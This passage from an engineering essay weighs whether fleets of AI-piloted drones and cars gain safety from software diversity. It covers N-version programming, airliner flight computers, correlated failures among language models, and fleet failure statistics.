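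Cost was a serious obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. AI has made them much cheaper to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The same geometrical mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the agents.

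In that experiment, voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. Another 27 programs never failed, so a buyer who could have identified one of them wouldn't have needed voting.

### Dissimilar computers in airliners

Airliners have used separately written programs since at least the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that help the wing produce lift at low speed. The programs ran on different microprocessors, and the system continuously compared their outputs. If the outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures.

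This design only has to detect a disagreement, not work out which program is right. It misses an error only if both programs make nearly the same one. Swedish State Railways used the same idea for signals, which turned red if two programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe response to disagreement. A drone in a fight may not have one, and a car that stops in the road is reasonably safe only while most other cars keep moving.

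One of Avizienis's former students cited the newer Airbus A320 as an example of the method in real-world use. Knight and Leveson replied that critical systems on airliners should fail at most about once in a billion hours, and that nobody had shown N-version programming could guarantee this.

Comparing outputs is harder with learned pilots. Two flap programs should calculate nearly the same number, but two good drivers can reasonably act differently, such as by steering left or right around a fallen branch. A system that disconnected at every such difference would rarely let the car drive, and one that averaged the two steering commands would hit the branch. It makes more sense for a safety monitor to check whether each plan is safe than to check whether the plans match.

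### Do learned pilots differ enough?

No one seems to have published figures on how often different companies' driving or flying software fails in the same situations. The closest evidence comes from code written by language models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. With programs from a single model, the gain was less than 30% of that. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

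A further problem is that capable models may behave alike even when different companies build them. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026), Ross, So and colleagues had seven language models trade a simulated asset in 64 situations. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then measured how closely the rest matched for each pair of models. More capable pairs matched more closely, and two capable models from different companies matched more closely than two weak models from the same company.

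This result comes from simulated finance and may not hold for vehicles. The sample was also small, at 21 pairs of models. Ross and colleagues list models from four companies, two from each, so only about three pairs can have shared a company, which is too few to conclude that sharing a company makes no difference. Models may also have matched because they both reasoned well rather than because they made the same errors.

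Still, the result is plausible as an extension of Eckhardt and Lee's idea. Strong models handle the easy cases that weak models often fail on, so their remaining failures may fall on the same hard cases. Ross and colleagues also cite Goel and others, who had found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

In another part of the study, Ross and colleagues gave every trader comments falsely claiming that the asset was overvalued. When language models did all the trading, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders. Each of these markets contained only one family of models, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture would have done better. In the study's mathematics, however, mixing families removes only the correlation that comes from their design and training, not the correlation that comes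 from shared surroundings. For vehicles, those surroundings would include jamming or an error in a map that every pilot uses.

Pilots from different companies may differ more than language models do, because their makers can use different sensors and private driving records, while language models learn from much the same public text. But if an air force gave every supplier the records from every drone, as proposed in the section on suppliers, each supplier's pilot would probably improve and the pilots would become more alike.

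The attacker trained to beat the Go program KataGo rarely beat other Go programs, but people who understood its trick could beat them. Two different pilots might therefore each resist attacks precisely tuned to the other and still share a weakness that an enemy can explain to its crews.

A buyer can measure how much two pilots' failures overlap by running both through the same simulated situations. Suppose each fails in 100 of 100,000 situations. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same situation about 0.1 times on average, so even one shared failure would be a warning that they are not independent. Five shared failures would be 50 times the expected number, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05 between the pilots' failures.

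### Two pilots for 1,000 aircraft

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 aircraft, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures of any two aircraft with the same pilot have a correlation of 0.1. In the mixed fleets, each pilot flies 500 aircraft. The table uses the variance formula from the section on shared failure, which adds up the correlations between all pairs of aircraft.

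| Fleet | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Two equally good pilots, no correlation between them | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| Two equally good pilots, correlation of 0.05 between them | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| Second pilot fails twice as often, no correlation | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| Second pilot fails twice as often, correlation of 0.05 | 1.5 | 10.6 |

Adding a second pilot that is just as good reduces the spread without raising the average. But adding one that fails twice as often, and partly in the same situations, raises both.

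Adding more pilots brings limited gains. If different pilots' failures have a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation can't fall below about 7.1, even if every aircraft has its own pilot.

The clearest benefit of using several pilots is that the whole fleet is less likely to fail at once. Suppose a single pilot has a flaw that disables all 1,000 aircraft on one day in 10,000. If two pilots each fly 500 aircraft and fail just as often, but independently, the whole fleet is out of action on only one day in 100 million. If half of each pilot's failures also affect the other, that rises to one day in 20,000. This overlap removes most of the protection against losing every aircraft at once.

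A weaker second pilot can still be worth having if simultaneous failures are harmful enough. Under the earlier formula, in which x failures on one day do x + kx² harm, the fleet with an unrelated second pilot that fails twice as often suffers less harm than the single-pilot fleet when k is above about 0.021. At that value, 100 failures on one day do about three times the harm of 100 on separate days. An air force that might lose a battle on such a day could easily accept more failures overall in exchange for fewer at once, but a taxi company with plenty of remote operators probably shouldn't.

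Testing takes longer too. With each pilot flying 500 aircraft, the three-million-hour test described earlier would take 600 days instead of 300. An operator that doesn't wait will know less about each pilot than it would have known about a single pilot shared by the whole fleet.

### A mixed fleet and a backup on board

Putting different pilots in different aircraft makes it less likely that one flaw will affect the whole fleet, but it doesn't help an aircraft whose own pilot fails. A second pilot on board can save that aircraft.

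Suppose every aircraft carries two pilots, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and their failures have a correlation of 0.05. Both would fail on about one day in 20,000. If each aircraft always recognized a failure and switched pilots in time, a fleet of 1,000 would average about one failure every 20 days, compared with one a day with a single pilot. If each aircraft recognized only 90% of failures, the fleet would average about one a week.

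The mixed fleet still has one failure a day on average, so a backup on board each aircraft protects much better against ordinary accidents. But with the backup, every aircraft carries the same two pilots, so a situation that neither can handle can still disable the whole fleet. Engineers may have little experience of such situations because they are rare.

### Five ways to add variety

| Option | Failures it reduces | Failures it leaves | Main costs |
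|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed fleet | Loss of every aircraft to one pilot's flaw | Flaws both pilots share, jamming, bad maps | Separate testing, possibly a weaker second pilot |
| Different backup or monitor in each aircraft | Failures of the main pilot that it recognizes in time | Dangers that both miss, flaws in the backup itself | Extra computing and sensors, false alarms |
| Reserve on the previous version | Regressions in the new version | Flaws in both versions | Reserve lacks the latest fixes |
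| Staggered updates | Bad updates that cause trouble during the delay | Older flaws, faults that stay hidden | Part of the fleet waits for repairs |
| Varied training | Mistakes due to chance in training | Gaps in shared data or instructions | More training, separate testing |

How a backup or monitor differs from the learned pilot matters more than how many programs there are. Ghanem notes that a fixed rule or a mathematical proof, for the faults it covers, doesn't share a learned model's blind spots. A simple ground-collision check is therefore likely to be more independent of a learned pilot than another network trained on the same flights. However, the check covers few dangers, while a second network might handle many.

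Keeping a reserve of vehicles on an older version probably takes the least work, because the software already exists and has a test record. If Waymo had kept a tenth of its fleet on the version from before August 2025, some cars would still have handled stopped school buses correctly, and Waymo could have spotted the regression by comparing the two groups. The reserve wouldn't have helped with flooded roads, because the affected software went back to March 2022. As with a rollback, the old version also has to stay compatible with current maps and servers.

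Staggered updates go further than a staged release by keeping part of the fleet on the old version even when the new one looks sound. This delay is dangerous when the update contains an urgent repair. In the earlier example, the fleet flew 20 missions a day and a new enemy tactic raised losses from 1% to 10%. If half of those missions used drones that received the repair 30 days late, the fleet would lose about 27 more aircraft (10 × 0.09 × 30). The operator could let urgent repairs skip the delay, but an intruder could then mark a harmful update as urgent.

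Engineers can easily vary the training by training the same design several times with different random choices, simulators or data. The language models' programs suggest that this may produce less variety than using different designs would. It also can't supply examples that are missing from the data. Suppose a company has 20,000 records, and a certain situation appears in one record in 10,000 on average. A pilot trained on all the records has about a 14% chance of never seeing that situation. If the company instead trains two pilots on 10,000 records each, each has a 37% chance of missing it, and the chance that both do is still 14%. The whole fleet is just as likely to be unprepared, and each pilot is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that closing gaps of this kind generally requires more data, so the company would do better to send cars somewhere new to collect it.
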